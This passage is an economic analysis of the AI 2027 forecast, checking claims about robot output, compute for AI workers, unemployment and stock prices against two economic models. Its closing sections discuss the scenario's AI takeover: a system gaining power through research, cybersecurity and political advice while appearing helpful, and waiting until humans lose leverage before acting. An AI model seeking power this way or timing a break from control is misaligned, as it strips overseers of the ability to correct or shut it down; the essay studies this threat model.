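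The target of a million robots a month is harder to judge. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the United States makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, one for each car. At that rate, making a million robots a month would take the whole industry. A 100-kilogram robot uses a twentieth of the material in a two-ton car, which would make the target easy, but its joints and hands are more intricate than most car parts. Neither economic model can be used to choose between these estimates.

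The story's luxurious basic income comes too early. If national output had doubled by late 2029, paying everyone today's average income would take half of it. When output doubles every year, households in Korinek and Suh's model invest 52 percent of it, so the payments would use up everything that is left. An AI that reinvested most of the output would leave even less. The story would need the luxury to come a few years later or the robot economy to grow a little more slowly.

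### Are there enough chips for millions of AI workers?

The story's numbers imply that a limited supply of chips wouldn't prevent AI from replacing office workers. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its best model. If each copy still thinks 30 times as fast as a person, as in March, together they equal 7.5 million people working around the clock, or about 31 million working 40 hours a week.

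The United States has roughly 100 million workers in cognitive occupations. Matching their hours would take about 19 percent of OpenBrain's compute. But in March, OpenBrain needed four copies of the model to match one top programmer. If other jobs also needed four, the figure would be 76 percent. OpenBrain has a fifth of the world's AI compute by August, so this would be only about 15 percent of the world total.

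OpenBrain would have to give up a lot of research to supply so many workers, which is a good economic reason for jobs to disappear slowly in 2027 even though AI can already do them. As long as a chip is worth more for research than for accounting, the company will keep using it for research. However, the calculation uses the story's assumption about the models' efficiency, and nobody yet knows how much compute an AI system with these abilities would need.

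### How fast can people change jobs?

Whether a one-point rise in unemployment is plausible depends on when AI takes over the jobs. Suppose a fifth of US jobs were remote in 2024, and AI has taken over a quarter of those, or 5 percent of all jobs, by October 2027. If people lost those jobs evenly over three years, unemployment would be about 0.4 points higher if they took the normal three months to find work, and 1.1 points higher if they took the eight months that the typical respondent expected in Korinek and colleagues' survey. If people lost all of those jobs after OpenBrain released a cheap remote worker in July 2027, unemployment would rise by 3 to 4 points. The story's one-point rise therefore fits a gradual loss of jobs but not a sudden one, unless firms mostly stop hiring rather than lay people off.

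In the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, very high pay draws large numbers of displaced workers into the new zones in 2028 to build factories. The high pay is consistent with the extreme 2026 scenario, in which wages outside the cognitive occupations rise by 34 percent because so few people move into them. But the workers move faster than in that scenario, where the workforce in those occupations grows by only about 14 percent. People might move faster in the story because AI systems direct each worker through a phone or smart glasses, so a former manager needs little training. Korinek and colleagues attribute the difficulty of changing occupation partly to occupation-specific skills, which would matter less under this kind of supervision.

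The number of workers who change occupation also limits how much output can grow before robots arrive. Suppose AI did all cognitive work in unlimited amounts, and people still did the other 37.6 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, and ignoring capital, output could rise to at most 2.7 times its old level if nobody changed occupation, and to 7 times if every displaced worker did. With the 14 percent increase from the extreme scenario, the limit is about 3 times. GDP could therefore rise rapidly at the end of 2027 without robots, but growth would soon depend on how many office workers had become builders and electricians.

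### The claims, sorted

| Claim in *AI 2027* | Mechanism | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote workers replaced, unemployment up one point | Length of job search | Consistent if jobs go gradually |
| Enough compute for millions of AI workers | Compute per worker | Consistent, on the story's own efficiency figures |
| Very high pay for factory builders, then human labour becomes obsolete | Scarcity of human work | Consistent |
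| Robot economy doubles in about a year | Output per unit of capital, saving | Constrained: needs 1.6 to 3 times Korinek and Suh's A, or more if factories take long to build |
| Robot economy outgrows its zones by early 2030 | Starting size, doubling time | Constrained: needs a very large start as well |
| Luxurious basic income by late 2029 | Consumption against investment | Constrained: conflicts with rapid reinvestment |
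| A million robots a month | Factory conversion | Out of reach: no robotics in the 2026 model |
| Stocks up 30 percent, Dow above one million | Profits and expectations | Out of reach: no stock market in either model |
| Research 50 times as fast | Feedback from AI to AI research | Out of reach |
| AI takes control | Aims and abilities of AI systems | Out of reach |

The Dow stood at about 40,000 when the story appeared, so reaching one million in under five years would be a 25-fold rise. In Korinek and Suh's model, competitors can always build more capital at cost, so owners' total wealth grows only as fast as the capital stock. At 18 percent a year, that wealth would little more than double in that time. A rise as large as the story's would require something the model leaves out, such as lasting monopoly profits for the leading AI companies.

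### Takeover without a boom

In *AI 2027*, people lose control before the robot economy exists, so none of the constraints in the table would prevent it. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. There are no robot zones yet, and two months earlier unemployment was still within its historical range. The AI system gets its power from running OpenBrain's research and cybersecurity, designing its own successor, and advising politicians who come to depend on it. Evidence that the robot economy would take ten years to double would not affect this part of the story.

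Such a change might barely show up in output. GDP counts what companies sell and invest, and OpenBrain keeps its most capable systems for internal use. A laboratory could make ten years' progress in one while the statistics showed little more than its purchases of chips and electricity. Data-centre spending of $400 billion is a little over 1 percent of US GDP. In an interview for The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether life in 2030 would still be recognisable. If the next few years went well and people kept AI under control, he could imagine most lives staying largely the same, with hyper-efficient robot factories in special zones nearby.

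Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks to AI progress, such as a shortage of compute, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. Sceptics who take both seriously expect a long feedback cycle. In a *software-only singularity*, AI improves its own software without waiting for new factories or for automation elsewhere. Most of the evidence for slow economic change concerns automation, so it can't be used against this scenario.

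The two main scenario models can't refute a fast take-off. Korinek and Suh fix the timetable of automation in advance, so a user can set full automation to arrive after one year instead of five. With that setting, wages would collapse after about six and a half months if the capital stock didn't grow, but the model can't test whether one year is realistic. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't generate a singularity, because it leaves out important feedback between research and automation, so it can't be evidence against one.

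The research claim does have an economic side, which is the weak-links question of how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 AI researchers thinking 50 times as fast as people, equal to 15 million human researchers, or 5,000 for each employee of a company with 3,000 staff. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that these AI researchers speed up algorithmic progress only 50-fold, because there isn't enough compute to run all their experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is one, a 50-fold gain is unremarkable, since researchers need to account for only 46 percent of the research input. If the elasticity is 0.5, experiments would have to account for just 2 percent, which is hard to believe in a field that spends so heavily on compute.

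Slow growth matters more after people lose control of the AI system. Even at the end of 2027, people in the story could probably still switch the system off, and they keep an advantage in physical force and nuclear weapons. The system also depends on them for electricity, repairs and new chips until robots can take over that work. If the robot economy doubled every 3.9 years instead of every year, people would keep this leverage many years longer.

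They would still have to notice the danger and act together. In *AI 2027* most of them see no reason to, because the AI system appears helpful and makes them richer. Kokotajlo and colleagues also argue that a system with plans for the whole universe would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years, but could lose everything by acting too early.
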